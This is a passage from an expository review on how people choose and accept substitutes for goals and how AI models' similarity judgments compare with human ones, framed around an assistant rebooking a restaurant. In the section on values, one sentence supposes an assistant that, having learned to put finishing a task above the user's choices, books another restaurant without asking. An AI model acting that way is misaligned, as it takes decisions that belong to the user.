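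Lissner found that a second task had more substitute value when it was harder or more similar to the first. Lewin connected the effect of difficulty with ambition, since someone who has just managed something hard may have less to prove by going back. The way the experimenter introduced the second task also mattered. Nowlis reexamined Lissner's figures in *The Influence of Success and Failure on the Resumption of an Interrupted Task* and found that when the two tasks seemed connected, 43% of people returned to the first in some way but none finished it. When the experimenter had separated the tasks, for instance by announcing an entirely new one, 70% returned to the first and finished it.

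A similar task was a much weaker substitute when the similarity had nothing to do with why the person was working. Adler interrupted children between seven and ten who were building a house for one child, say Johnny, and had them build an identical house for Mary. The two tasks have almost the same description, but the second leaves Johnny without a house. The younger children could see that the tasks were alike, but Mary's house had no substitute value for them. It had some for the older children, mainly when the experimenter stressed building a house rather than whom it was for. Lewin concluded that seeing a similarity between two activities is not enough to make one a substitute for the other.

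Mahler let children aged six to ten complete an interrupted task by talking it through instead of doing it. The average substitute value was 2.3 for finishing by action and 1.2 for finishing by talking. Talking worked very well for sums, because the child wanted an answer, but did practically nothing for making a box, because the child wanted the box itself. Silently thinking the task through had no measurable value for either kind of task, and Lewin took this to mean that part of the goal was often to let somebody else know.

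The substitutes children accepted also depended on the situation. Sliosberg offered three- to six-year-olds a piece of cardboard in place of chocolate. In a game, nearly all of them took it, and some started chewing. Outside a game, 17% of the three- and four-year-olds accepted the cardboard if it was offered first, and children who had already started eating real chocolate refused it. Children were also less willing to accept a substitute when their need was stronger.

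Nowlis's experiment is the best evidence that a substitute need not resemble the original, though it also shows a weakness in the method. She gave male undergraduates a puzzle that involved steering eight small balls into the cogs of a wheel. She interrupted each student after the sixth ball, gave him a 15-piece jigsaw to finish, and then pretended to be busy for two minutes. Among 20 students who heard no comment on either puzzle, 25% went back to the wheel and finished it. Among 20 others who ran an errand for her instead of doing the jigsaw, 70% went back. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the jigsaw a substitute value of 2.8. The jigsaw had little in common with the wheel, yet it reduced returns about as much as Lissner's closely matched tasks had. Nowlis suggested that the students had the same reasons for doing both puzzles, which were to finish, to do well and to avoid doing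 badly.

However, the figure of 2.8 depends on what counts as going back to the wheel and on what Nowlis said to the students. Another 15% of the jigsaw group went back to the wheel without finishing it, and 35% chose it when Nowlis asked which puzzle they wanted to do again. Counting these students too, 75% went back. When Nowlis said nothing about the wheel, 75% of the students she praised for the jigsaw went back to the wheel and finished it, compared with 40% of those she told had been slow at the jigsaw. Across all nine combinations of praise, criticism and silence, the substitute value of the same jigsaw ranged from 0.93 to 4.6. How hard the students found the jigsaw, relative to the wheel, did not predict the results.

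Oddly, succeeding at the substitute made people keener on the original. If a diner loves the replacement restaurant and then books Lucia for the following week, the replacement may have given them a taste for Italian food rather than failed.

In *The Interruption of Tasks*, Prentice (1944) reviewed these and other contradictions and suggested that the person's goal was often broader than the task, something like pleasing the experimenter or proving one's ability. His main evidence was an experiment on memory for interrupted tasks, which is hard to rely on after Ghibellini and Meier's results. But the idea fits the jigsaw well, because a student who wants to show that he is good at puzzles can do it with either puzzle.

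### Several routes to one goal

*Goal-systems theory* builds on the same thought. It treats a person's goals and the means of reaching them as a network of ideas, with abstract goals at the top and concrete activities below. Two activities can replace each other if they lead to the same goal. Goals can replace each other as well. Wright, Quintiliani and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Two Theory-Based, Fully Automated Telephone Interventions*, give the example of someone who wants to exercise regularly and eat well, both for the sake of health. For this person, jogging and eating vegetables are as interchangeable as the members of one of Barsalou's goal-derived categories, even though the activities are very different. The theory predicts that the more replaceable a goal seems, the less likely people are to keep pursuing it, so someone who starts jogging may stop trying to eat well.

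Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfinality*, distinguish means that serve one goal from *multifinal* means, which serve several at once. Most ordinary plans are multifinal. A birthday dinner lets friends celebrate, see each other and eat, while a trip to the theatre would serve only the first two goals. An assistant that has found one purpose behind a request can therefore still choose a poor substitute, because there may be another purpose. It can also combine alternatives, such as theatre tickets and a quick meal beforehand.

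People are not very accurate judges of which means will work. In the theory, a means that serves more goals has a weaker link to each one, an effect called *dilution*. For example, people tend to think that a mouthwash sold for whitening teeth and preventing cavities whitens less well than one sold only for whitening. A substitute that serves several goals may therefore look worse than it is.

People can judge a means to be more effective when it harms some other goal. Schumpe and colleagues asked 96 Americans with tattoos why they had got one, how painful it was, and how well it had served its purpose. The more pain people reported, the more effective they thought the tattoo had been, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlation could have other explanations, but the effect also appeared in an experiment in which students read about a mouthwash. Students who saw a label with the slogan "It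 burns – but it kills the germs" expected the mouthwash to work better than those whose label promised no burn.

Schumpe and colleagues apply this to things people can't have. In 1972 Dade County, Florida, banned detergents containing phosphates. Residents of Miami, where the ban applied, then rated these detergents as better at cleaning than residents of Tampa did. The usual explanation is that people resent losing a freedom and want the forbidden thing more. If a fully booked restaurant has a similar effect, Lucia becomes more attractive just as the assistant starts looking for a replacement.

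### Burritos, chocolate and contrast

Comparison with the missing item is also central to the food experiments in *More Similar but Less Satisfying* (Huh, Vosgerau and Morewedge, 2016), which studied two kinds of replacement for a food that someone craves. A *within-category* substitute is the same sort of food, such as store-brand chocolate in place of gourmet chocolate. A *cross-category* substitute is a different sort of food that serves the same basic goal, such as a granola bar.

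*With Food, Similar Substitutes Are Less Satisfying*, a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an online study in which 101 people saw sets of three foods, one desired food and two possible replacements. In one set, the desired food was a burrito from the restaurant chain Chipotle, and the replacements were a store-brand frozen burrito and KFC fried chicken. People rated the within-category replacement, such as the frozen burrito, as more similar to the food they wanted and more likely to satisfy the craving. But when they rated how much they would enjoy eating each food, they gave the cross-category replacement, such as the chicken, the higher rating.

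Next, people chose between real snacks. Most of those who had tasted a piece of gourmet chocolate preferred chocolate-covered peanuts to a granola bar as a substitute, and the stronger their craving, the more likely they were to choose the peanuts. But people who could sample both snacks first were equally likely to choose either.

To find out which snack worked better, the researchers looked at whether people went back to the original, much as Lewin's students had. People who had snacked on the granola bar later ate less gourmet chocolate than those who had snacked on the peanuts, and about as much as those who had been eating gourmet chocolate all along. Most people had chosen the peanuts, but the peanuts satisfied the craving less.

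Huh and colleagues attribute this to *contrast*. The substitute most like the desired food is also the easiest to compare with it, so people notice every way in which it is worse. Someone eating a frozen burrito thinks of the better burrito, but few people judge fried chicken against a burrito. People don't foresee this comparison when they choose. If so, similarity should do no harm when the substitute is as good as the desired food, and in the experiments the cross-category food did lose its advantage in that case.

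A simple formula, which is an illustration and not part of the paper, makes the condition easier to see. Let $q_0$ be the quality of the desired item, $q$ the quality of the substitute, and $s$ their similarity, from 0 to 1:

$$\text{satisfaction}=q+s\,\big[\,b-c\,(q_0-q)\,\big]$$

Here $b$ is the benefit of getting something like what one wanted, and $c$ is how much an unfavourable comparison hurts. Similarity increases satisfaction when the shortfall $q_0-q$ is smaller than $b/c$, and reduces it when the shortfall is larger. Suppose that $b=2$, $c=1$ and the desired burrito has a quality of 10. If both substitutes have a quality of 6, a frozen burrito with a similarity of 0.9 scores 4.2 and fried chicken with a similarity of 0.3 scores 5.4. If both have a quality of 9, the frozen burrito scores 9.9 and the fried chicken scores 9.3.

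Arens and Hamilton (2016) found further support for this in *Why Focusing on the Similarity of Substitutes Leaves a Lot to Be Desired*, which studied people who were dieting, listening to songs or eating snacks in a laboratory. People who focused on how the substitute differed from the missing item later wanted the missing item less than people who focused on the similarities. An assistant may therefore do better to propose "takeaway, so the children can eat straight away" than "takeaway, which is the closest I could get to your table". In a separate paper, Arens and Hamilton replicated the mismatch between the substitutes people choose and the ones that work, and found limits to it.

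These results pose a problem for training an AI system on human judgments of similarity. The participants' similarity ratings were sensible, because a frozen burrito is more like a Chipotle burrito than fried chicken is. Their mistake was to expect the more similar food to satisfy them better. A model in full representational alignment with them would also place the two burritos close together, and if it then offered the nearest item, it would repeat the mistake. Asking people which substitute would satisfy them doesn't solve the problem, because that is the question the participants got wrong. Training on what people do or say after they have had the substitute would be better, although this data takes longer to collect.

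It is unclear how far the effect extends beyond snacks, though the researchers suggest that it may apply to dream jobs and holidays. Contrast should matter most for things people enjoy for their own sake, and very little for a goal that is only a step towards something else. A traveller who misses the eight o'clock train has no reason to dwell on the difference if the quarter past eight still gets them to the meeting on time. People enjoy a birthday dinner for its own sake, as they do the chocolate, so a mediocre Italian restaurant might well disappoint the guest more than a good sushi bar would. This is a guess, however, and the guest might turn down the sushi bar anyway.

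### When the shop chooses

Online supermarkets worry about whether customers will accept substitutes. A product can be in stock when a customer orders it but gone by the time the shop packs the order. The shop then usually picks a replacement, which the customer can accept or reject on delivery. Hoang and Breugelmans (2022), in *Sorry, the product you ordered is out of stock*, report that this had happened to more than a quarter of online grocery shoppers in the previous six months, and that 30–45% of shoppers are dissatisfied with the replacements they get.

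In an experiment, 3,405 British shoppers used a simulated online shop. Each person reported which products in a category they had bought over the past year, then chose an item from a page of pictures and prices. They were then told that the item had sold out and shown a single replacement, randomly assigned to be either the same brand in another flavour or the same flavour from another brand. The table gives the share who accepted the replacement.

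| Product | Same flavour, other brand | Same brand, other flavour | Replacement bought before | Replacement not bought before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cereal | 40.7% | 21.0% | 62.0% | 29.2% |
| Crisps | 64.5% | 34.5% | 81.0% | 49.5% |
| Frozen pizza | 79.2% | 63.1% | 88.0% | 63.8% |
| Margarine | 55.5% | 65.0% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Ketchup | 54.5% | 71.0% | 83.6% | 55.8% |

People were more likely to accept a substitute that kept the flavour when buying cereal, crisps or pizza, and one that kept the brand when buying margarine or ketchup. Hoang and Breugelmans had predicted this from the way the products differ. Each brand of cereal comes in many flavours, and none is objectively better than another. Margarine and ketchup come in only a few varieties, so people choose mainly by quality and price, and use the brand to judge them. In a statistical model that allowed for other influences, keeping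 the flavour raised acceptance by 26 to 30 percentage points for cereal, crisps and pizza, and keeping the brand raised it by 18 or 19 points for margarine and ketchup.

So the weights in Deshpande and colleagues' sum have to be different for cereal and ketchup. A shop can at least look up a product's category, but an assistant has no similar record of the intent behind a dinner.

Past purchases made an even more consistent difference. In all five categories, shoppers were more likely to accept a product they had bought before that matched on the *less* important attribute than an unfamiliar product that matched on the more important one. The acceptance rates were 68% and 60% for crisps, and 84% and 61% for margarine. Some of these groups were small (only 19 people were offered familiar crisps of the same brand). The researchers also couldn't randomize what people had bought before, so part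 of the gap may reflect shoppers who are less picky. But past purchases still raised acceptance after the researchers allowed for how many different products each person bought.

This suggests that an assistant may learn more from a person's past choices than from how close an option is to the request. Among shoppers with a suitable past purchase, Hoang and Breugelmans estimate that choosing one of those purchases at random would give a 66% acceptance rate, and that their full set of rules would raise it to 75%. However, groceries are an easy case, because people buy margarine for much the same reason every time. A person's last ten restaurant bookings may include eight business lunches, which are little help in choosing where to hold a birthday.

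The experiment also didn't test whether people would have liked the substitutes they accepted. They didn't buy or eat anything, and the difference in price between the original and the replacement had no significant effect, which the researchers attribute to the hypothetical setting. Whether people like what they accept could matter most for supermarkets' own brands, which shoppers accepted more often than a different well-known brand when the flavour stayed the same (44.5% against 39.5% for cereal, and 76.4% against 69.2% for pizza and crisps together). Own brands often imitate the leading product, so shoppers may see them as the closest match. But Huh and colleagues use a store-brand copy as their example of a substitute that invites comparison. If the copy is noticeably worse, a shop that learns only from acceptance rates could keep sending customers substitutes that they accept but don't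 enjoy.

### Things that go together

A shop can also make the mistake of offering a complement, like the taxi to Lucia, instead of a substitute. The Shopping Queries Dataset, which Reddy and colleagues at Amazon released in 2022, helps developers to train and test search systems on this distinction. It contains about 130,000 shopping queries in English, Spanish and Japanese, and about 2.6 million judgments of how well a particular product fits a query. Each judgment takes one of four labels:

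- *Exact*: the product meets every specification in the query.
- *Substitute*: the product fails some part of the query but could do the same job, such as a fleece for someone who searched for a sweater.
- *Complement*: the product doesn't answer the query but would be useful alongside one that does, such as track pants for someone who searched for running shoes.
- *Irrelevant*: the product has no useful connection with the query.

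The definition of a substitute is based on purpose, so these labels are more relevant to goals than similarity ratings are. But the people assigning them see only the query, so they must imagine a typical shopper. A fleece can replace a sweater for someone who is cold, but not for a child whose school uniform includes a sweater. Complements are also by far the rarest of the four labels. A model could mistake most of them for substitutes and still score high on overall accuracy, so anyone using such a model to choose replacements should check for that error separately.

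The error matters more for an agent that buys things than for a search page. A shopper who sees track pants among the running shoes can scroll past them, but an agent told to buy running shoes might order the pants. A model that learns from text can easily make this error, because it may treat running shoes and track pants as similar just because they appear in the same shops and the same sentences.

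## Objects, words and actions compared in people and models

A model that treats track pants as a replacement for running shoes has a different similarity structure from the shopper who wants the shoes. Researchers have measured such differences many times, mostly with the names and pictures of everyday objects. They have studied words and sentences less, actions even less, and goals very little, so there is less evidence on the topics that are more relevant to substitutes.

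The survey *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* sorts this research by its aim. *Measuring* alignment means finding out how far two systems already agree, for example by comparing a vision model with people. *Bridging* means putting two systems' representations into one shared space. Neuroscientists do this to pool brain scans from different people, and engineers do it to connect an image model with a text model. *Increasing* alignment means changing at least one of the systems, usually by training a model on human judgments.

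An assistant looking for another restaurant could benefit from all three. Measuring agreement would show how often it ranks the alternatives as the diner does. Bridging would translate the diner's preferences into terms the assistant already uses, and increasing agreement would mean retraining it on substitutes that people had accepted. General improvements in a model don't necessarily increase agreement. The survey cites evidence that the best-performing object-recognition models often agree less with human similarity judgments.

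### Everyday objects

The largest comparisons use the THINGS objects, for which more than 12,000 people have made 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave each of two models the same number of triplets. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. An algorithm then scored every object on 66 dimensions selected to predict the choices, such as how strongly the object is related to food.

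Thirty-one of ChatGPT-3.5's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. Like people, both models had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. They lacked the human dimensions for red, white and black, and they divided some categories more finely, with a separate dimension for vegetables. People sometimes matched two objects by colour where ChatGPT-3.5 used a property such as being protective. This difference would hardly matter when replacing a hammer, but it could lead to a poor choice of tablecloth.

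Du and colleagues also found that a model's similarity structure can depend on how researchers extract it. For Qwen2-VL, an open model that handles images and text, a similarity table built from its odd-one-out answers had a correlation of 0.70 with people's table, while one built from the cosine similarity of its embeddings had a correlation of only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, a text model, the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. An assistant that asks a model to choose among several bookings may therefore get a different result from one that searches the same model's embeddings.

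Newer models still fall well short of the human ceiling on individual choices. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL on 453,642 triplets. The table gives the share of answers that matched people's. Guessing would match 33.3% of the time, and the ceiling is 68.7%.

| Model size (parameters) | Answering at once | Reasoning first | After training on human judgments |
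|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Of the three models, the largest did worst when it answered immediately and best when it reasoned first. The training in the last column used explanations as well as answers. For each triplet, E and colleagues removed the human dimensions one at a time to see which one most affected the predicted choice. Another language model wrote a short explanation around that dimension, and Qwen learned to give the explanation before its answer. Naming the dimension in the prompt, without training, lowered the smallest model's score from 53.4% to 49.0%. A small model may therefore not benefit much from being told which aspect of a request matters.

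Models and people appear to agree more when their whole similarity tables are compared than when their individual choices are. An older Qwen model matched 59.3% of people's choices after the same training, yet its similarity table for 48 objects correlated 0.81 with theirs. Disagreement among people explains part of the shortfall in choices. Even so, someone who saw only the 0.81 would probably overestimate how often the model picks the same pair as a person.

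Vision models have particular trouble with comparisons between broad categories. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that standard models matched people on only 36% to 57% of these triplets. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. To correct such errors, the researchers adapted a "teacher" model to human judgments, used it to label many new triplets, and trained other models on those labels. This training moved the lizards closer to other animals and raised agreement above the human ceiling of 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better standard vision models.

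These broad comparisons matter for substitutes because a good replacement can belong to a different category from the original, as when theatre tickets replace a birthday dinner. The training also brought the models' uncertainty closer to people's hesitation. On broad comparisons, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. An assistant could use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the user, since a silent substitution is risky when people would find it hard to choose between two alternatives.

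### What makes a language model more human-like

Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 language models and found that the design choice that best predicted human-like answers was *instruction tuning*, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses. Models with wider internal layers and models that could take in longer texts also gave more human-like answers. Larger models were generally more human-like, but size did not reliably improve the prediction once the analysis accounted for the other factors.

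A few developers have released versions of their models from different stages of training. In these models, agreement with people rose after training on example responses, and again after training on pairs of better and worse responses. It changed less after training on problems with checkable answers, often in mathematics and code. There were too few of these models to be sure of the pattern.

General ability did not reliably predict agreement with people. GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than did some open models that score much lower on standard reasoning tests. FastText, a set of word embeddings from the 2010s that is tiny by comparison, did notably well.

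Models trained on images as well as text agreed with people no more than text-only models did, and after controlling for other factors they agreed less. By contrast, Du and colleagues found that their image model, Gemini, was closer to people than their text model was. But Gemini saw pictures, as the people had, while Studdiford and colleagues gave all their models only the objects' names. Few of Studdiford and colleagues' 77 models had learned from images, so their result on image training is also less certain than the rest of their analysis.

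Studdiford and colleagues repeated the work with 213 emotion words, which are abstract like many goals, and instruction-tuned models again agreed with people clearly more than models without instruction tuning. This evidence is only correlational, though. Models without instruction tuning often continue a text instead of answering the question in it, so some of their disagreement with people may come from muddled answers. If so, instruction tuning may improve a model's ability to report similarities more than it improves the similarities themselves.

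### Learning from a few examples

An assistant that judges similarity the way a person does should need fewer examples to learn what that person wants. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) developed a theory of this effect and tested it on vision models in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*.

The theory imagines a teacher who can see a new object and a student who can't. The teacher describes the object only by answering questions of the form "is it closer to this or to that?" If the two have different similarity structures, some of the answers will mislead the student. When they disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of all comparisons, each answer carries at most this many bits of information:

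$$C(\varepsilon)=1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

With no disagreement, each answer gives the student one bit of information. At 10% disagreement it gives 0.53 bits, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers. At 30% it gives 0.12 bits, and the student needs more than eight times as many. At 50% the answers give no information. But at 90% each answer gives 0.53 bits again, because a student who knows that the answers are usually backwards can reverse them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, in which students learn well at high or low alignment and badly in between.

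Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments, and the results followed a U-shaped curve. The models most aligned with people learned best from a handful of labelled pictures, and the least aligned models did better than those in the middle. The order was the same for photographs that fool most image classifiers. By one measure of alignment, the five most aligned models classified 60% of these photographs correctly, the five least aligned 31%, and the five closest to average 10%.

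The reason low alignment helped is unclear. In the theory, it helps only if the student disagrees with the teacher on more than half of all comparisons. The experiments measured how far each model's alignment was from the average across models, which need not be 50%. Models of the same design also tended to have similar alignment. All the BEiT models, for example, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so something else about their design may explain their success.

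Even if this benefit is real, it would help little with silent substitution. An assistant that consistently disagrees with a person becomes helpful once someone notices and reverses its rankings, but by then it may have booked the wrong restaurant. The low-disagreement end of the curve is more practical. If the theory carries over to goals, reducing disagreement from 30% to 10% would cut the corrections a person has to make by more than three quarters.

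### Words that appear in the same places

Models that learn from text have a further difficulty, because words with very different meanings can appear in the same contexts. Early word embeddings relied entirely on such contexts. A word got a similar list of numbers to another word if the two often had the same neighbours. Suppose, with invented counts, that a program records how often three verbs occur near four nouns:

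| Verb | table | flight | appointment | refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| reserve | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| cancel | 7 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

The cosine similarity of "book" and "reserve" is $116/\sqrt{245\times86}\approx0.80$, and that of "book" and "cancel" is $215/\sqrt{245\times210}\approx0.95$. "Book" is closer to its opposite than to its synonym because people book and cancel the same kinds of things, and the counts don't record that canceling undoes booking.

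SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs from 2015, tests whether a model confuses association with similarity. The people who rated the pairs were told to judge similarity and ignore mere association, so "clothes" and "closet" get a low rating even though they often occur together. The test was hard for traditional word embeddings. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses it to compare such embeddings with the representations in Llama 3 70B, a much larger language model.

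However, a single correlation over all 999 pairs doesn't show how a model handles opposites, and the problem persists in embeddings of whole sentences. In the example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, negating one of two long sentences made them more similar. An assistant that uses cosine similarity to search a list of possible actions could still retrieve cancelling when it needs booking, even though a current chat model would hardly confuse the two if asked directly.

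Text also leaves out some of what people know about things. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language models on about 4,442 words. The models did well on features that don't depend on the senses or movement and poorly on those that do. A diner's reasons for preferring one dish to another depend partly on the senses.

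### Good ratings, different structure

A model can predict how people rate individual sentences but still differ from them on how similar the sentences are to one another. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had language models and 211 students rate 240 sentences. The sentences included idioms, jokes, sarcasm and Gen Z slang, along with altered versions such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet". Each sentence had 40 questions, such as whether it was sarcastic or concerning, answered on a scale from 1 to 10.

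For the first comparison, the researchers averaged the ratings within each type of sentence and correlated the models' averages with the students'. For the second, they treated a sentence's 40 ratings as a point in space, measured the distance between every two sentences, and correlated the models' distances with the students'. These were the overall results when the models got the same instructions as the students:

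| Model | Agreement on ratings | Agreement on structure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.31 | 0.49 |

All the models except Llama matched the ratings better than the structure. Llama's agreement on structure fell to 0.19 when the researchers tightened the instructions, though its agreement on ratings hardly changed. Structure was especially hard to match for idioms and slang, whose meaning can't be worked out from the individual words.

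Larger models in the Gemma series did not consistently agree more with people. Agreement on the structure of slang rose from 0.43 in the 27-billion-parameter model to 0.69 in a newer 31-billion-parameter model, but agreement on emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the series.

Part of the gap between ratings and structure may come from how Bollepally and colleagues measured them. Averaging over many sentences removes much of the noise in the ratings, whereas the distance between two sentences contains the noise from both. Ratings may also be more useful than structure for choosing substitutes. An assistant that could predict how acceptable a diner would find each alternative wouldn't need to know how similar the alternatives are to one another. But it would have to predict acceptability for that diner's purpose, and the 40 questions were about tone and meaning.

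### Sixty everyday actions

Actions are more closely tied to goals than objects or words are, because people usually act for a reason. A person jogging for fitness and a person running for a bus move in much the same way but want different things. In *Behavioral and neural representations en route to intuitive action understanding*, Tarhan, De Freitas and Konkle (2021) investigated which kind of similarity people notice when nobody tells them what to look for.

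Researchers took 60 everyday actions from a government survey of how Americans spend their time and found a 2.5-second video of each. Nineteen people watched all the videos, then dragged a still image from each one into a circle on a screen, placing similar actions close together. The instructions deliberately left "similar" undefined. Sports formed one cluster, cooking another, and getting dressed or groomed a third. When 20 new people did the same task, their average arrangement had a correlation of 0.89 with the first group's.

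Three more groups of 20 arranged the images as instructed, one by visual appearance, one by body movements, and one by the actors' goals. Tarhan and colleagues then tested how well each of these arrangements predicted the free one. They left out one action, such as running, fitted a regression to the 1,711 pairs of other actions, and used it to predict the 59 pairs that included running. They repeated this for every action. Goals were clearly the best predictor.

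The guided arrangements overlapped, since actions with similar goals often look alike too. The researchers therefore also calculated how much of the variation in the free arrangement each one explained by itself:

| Source of the explained variation | First experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 16.0% | 17.0% |
| Movements only | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Appearance only | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Shared by two or all three | 12.2% | 13.7% |
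| *Estimated maximum for any prediction* | *24%* | *31%* |

People agreed with each other only moderately, which sets a maximum on how much any prediction could explain, so 16 per cent is not as low as it may seem. The explained parts add up to slightly more than the maximum because the maximum is an estimate. Goals alone explained about six times as much as movements alone.

People seem to compare actions by purpose without being told to, but actions with similar goals are not always substitutes. Chopping vegetables and boiling pasta both help to make dinner, and most people would probably place them together, yet one can't replace the other. They are complements, and an assistant that learned from these arrangements could confuse complements with substitutes.

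The goals were also limited to those a viewer could infer from a short clip. A clip of a restaurant might show that four people want to eat, but not that one of them has a birthday.

### Video models and captions

Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, compared models with people on a different set of videos, 250 three-second clips of two people interacting. They told 245 participants to focus on what the people in the clips were doing, and collected 49,484 odd-one-out judgments. They tested vision models on the clips and text models on one-sentence captions of the clips.

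Each model's score was its squared rank correlation with people's similarity table. The human ceiling was 0.213. The best text model reached 0.134 and the best video model 0.124. V-JEPA 2.1, a recent model that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, reached only 0.058. The best match to people's judgments therefore came from captions, although the participants had seen only the videos. Captions may help because they name the action and leave out most of the background.

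*Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) suggests another reason for the video models' poor results. People judge an interaction partly by how the two bodies stand and face each other, and most vision models fail to capture this.

The video models improved considerably when Garcia and Isik trained them on the human judgments. Suppose that people matched clips $i$ and $j$ and rejected clip $k$ as the odd one out. With $d$ as the cosine distance between two clips, the training gave the model a penalty of

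$$\max\{0,\ d(i,j)-d(i,k)+0.2\}$$

The penalty is zero only when the rejected clip is at least 0.2 farther from $i$ than the matching clip. If the distances are 0.30 and 0.35, the model ranks the clips correctly but still gets a penalty of 0.15. A second part of the training pushed the model's whole table of distances towards people's. After both parts of the training, V-JEPA 2.1 scored 0.165 on clips it had not trained on, and a larger model, V-JEPA 2, scored 0.172, or about 81% of the ceiling. Training on the best text model's similarities instead of people's gave only 0.123, so people's judgments must have contained information missing from the captions.

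The same penalty could apply to goals, with the request as $i$, an accepted substitute as $j$ and a rejected one as $k$. Encouragingly, fewer than 50,000 judgments made such a difference, but the final test used only 50 clips, and the participants were mostly students. They also judged what people were doing, which is easier to see than why, so a model that learned their judgments perfectly might still group the jogger with the person running for the bus.

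### Whether capable models converge

Some of these differences might disappear as models improve. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that capable models are converging on a single representation of the world. Text and pictures both record the same reality, and the more tasks a model has to handle, the fewer representations work for all of them, so different models should end up with much the same one. If human minds have adapted to the same reality, models' representations should come to resemble people's as well.

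*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes a related argument for a shared structure, based on brain recordings, how children learn concepts, how smells are perceived, and Du and colleagues' object judgments.

Tests of convergence have had mixed results. Gröger and colleagues found much stronger support for convergence on neighbours than on overall distances. Muttenthaler and colleagues, in their work on levels of abstraction, found that vision models with different training objectives had dissimilar structures. These became much more alike after the researchers trained all the models towards human judgments, so in that case the agreement came from human data rather than capability. GPT-5.4's mediocre result on objects suggests that models can also converge on each other without converging on people.

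In any case, convergence would help less with goals than with objects. Facts about the world may largely determine how similar a lion and a tiger are, but they don't determine whether a birthday guest would rather eat at nine or go somewhere else.

The main objection to a single structure is that people's similarity judgments shift with context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), an early report on the THINGS judgments, gives an example. People might match "tomato" with "milk" when the third item is "table", since both are food, but perhaps not when it is "wine", which has more in common with milk. A fixed map can account for both choices if wine is closer to milk than tomato is, without any change in the distance between tomato and milk.

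A change of purpose is harder to handle, because how similar two bookings are depends on whether they are for birthday guests or parents of small children. Supporters of convergence can reply that a capable model could learn how similarity depends on purpose, and that models might converge on those rules instead of on a single set of similarity judgments. This seems possible, but the model would have to respond to changes of purpose and ignore changes that don't matter.

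An earlier language model failed at the second part. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compares three ways of measuring how someone organises concepts: lists of features, triplet judgments and direct ratings of pairs. People's structures were much the same whichever method the researchers used. The model's triplet judgments explained 80% of the variance in people's triplet judgments, but its pair ratings explained only 51% of the variance in people's pair ratings and 14% of the variance in their triplet judgments. An assistant with this fault might rank the same restaurants differently when someone rewords the question, even if the reason for the dinner hasn't changed.

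## How language models arrange human values

Researchers have also compared people and models on *values*, the standards, such as generosity or thrift, that guide someone's choice of goals. Values can determine which substitute a person accepts. If the birthday guest's friends can book either an expensive late table at Lucia or a cheap early one somewhere else, friends who put generosity above thrift will probably choose Lucia. Models also pick up values in training, and an assistant that learned to put finishing a task above respecting the user's choices may book the other restaurant without asking.

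A model could share a person's values and still choose the wrong substitute, because the right choice also depends on the person's circumstances. Two families with identical values may need different dinners because only one has small children. Values that go together may also not be interchangeable. Someone who cares about honesty probably cares about keeping promises, but telling the truth doesn't make up for breaking a promise. Neither people nor models always act on the values they state. Evidence about values is therefore more useful for finding likely disagreements about goals than for ruling them out.

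### Sorting 140 moral statements

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people and 12 language models arrange the same 140 statements by moral priority. The statements covered matters such as theft, pollution, family duty, ambition and the right to refuse medical treatment. The method, called a *Q-sort*, requires each person to put every statement into one of nine columns, and each column holds a fixed number:

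| Column | +4 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

Most people would probably agree with nearly all the statements, but 56 of the statements must be placed below zero. A diner who can't keep all three of their planned restaurant, time and price similarly has to decide which matter most.

The models ranked all 140 statements, and a program used each ranking to fill the columns. The researchers ran each model ten times at each of two temperatures (a higher temperature makes a model's output more random), which gave 240 sorts.

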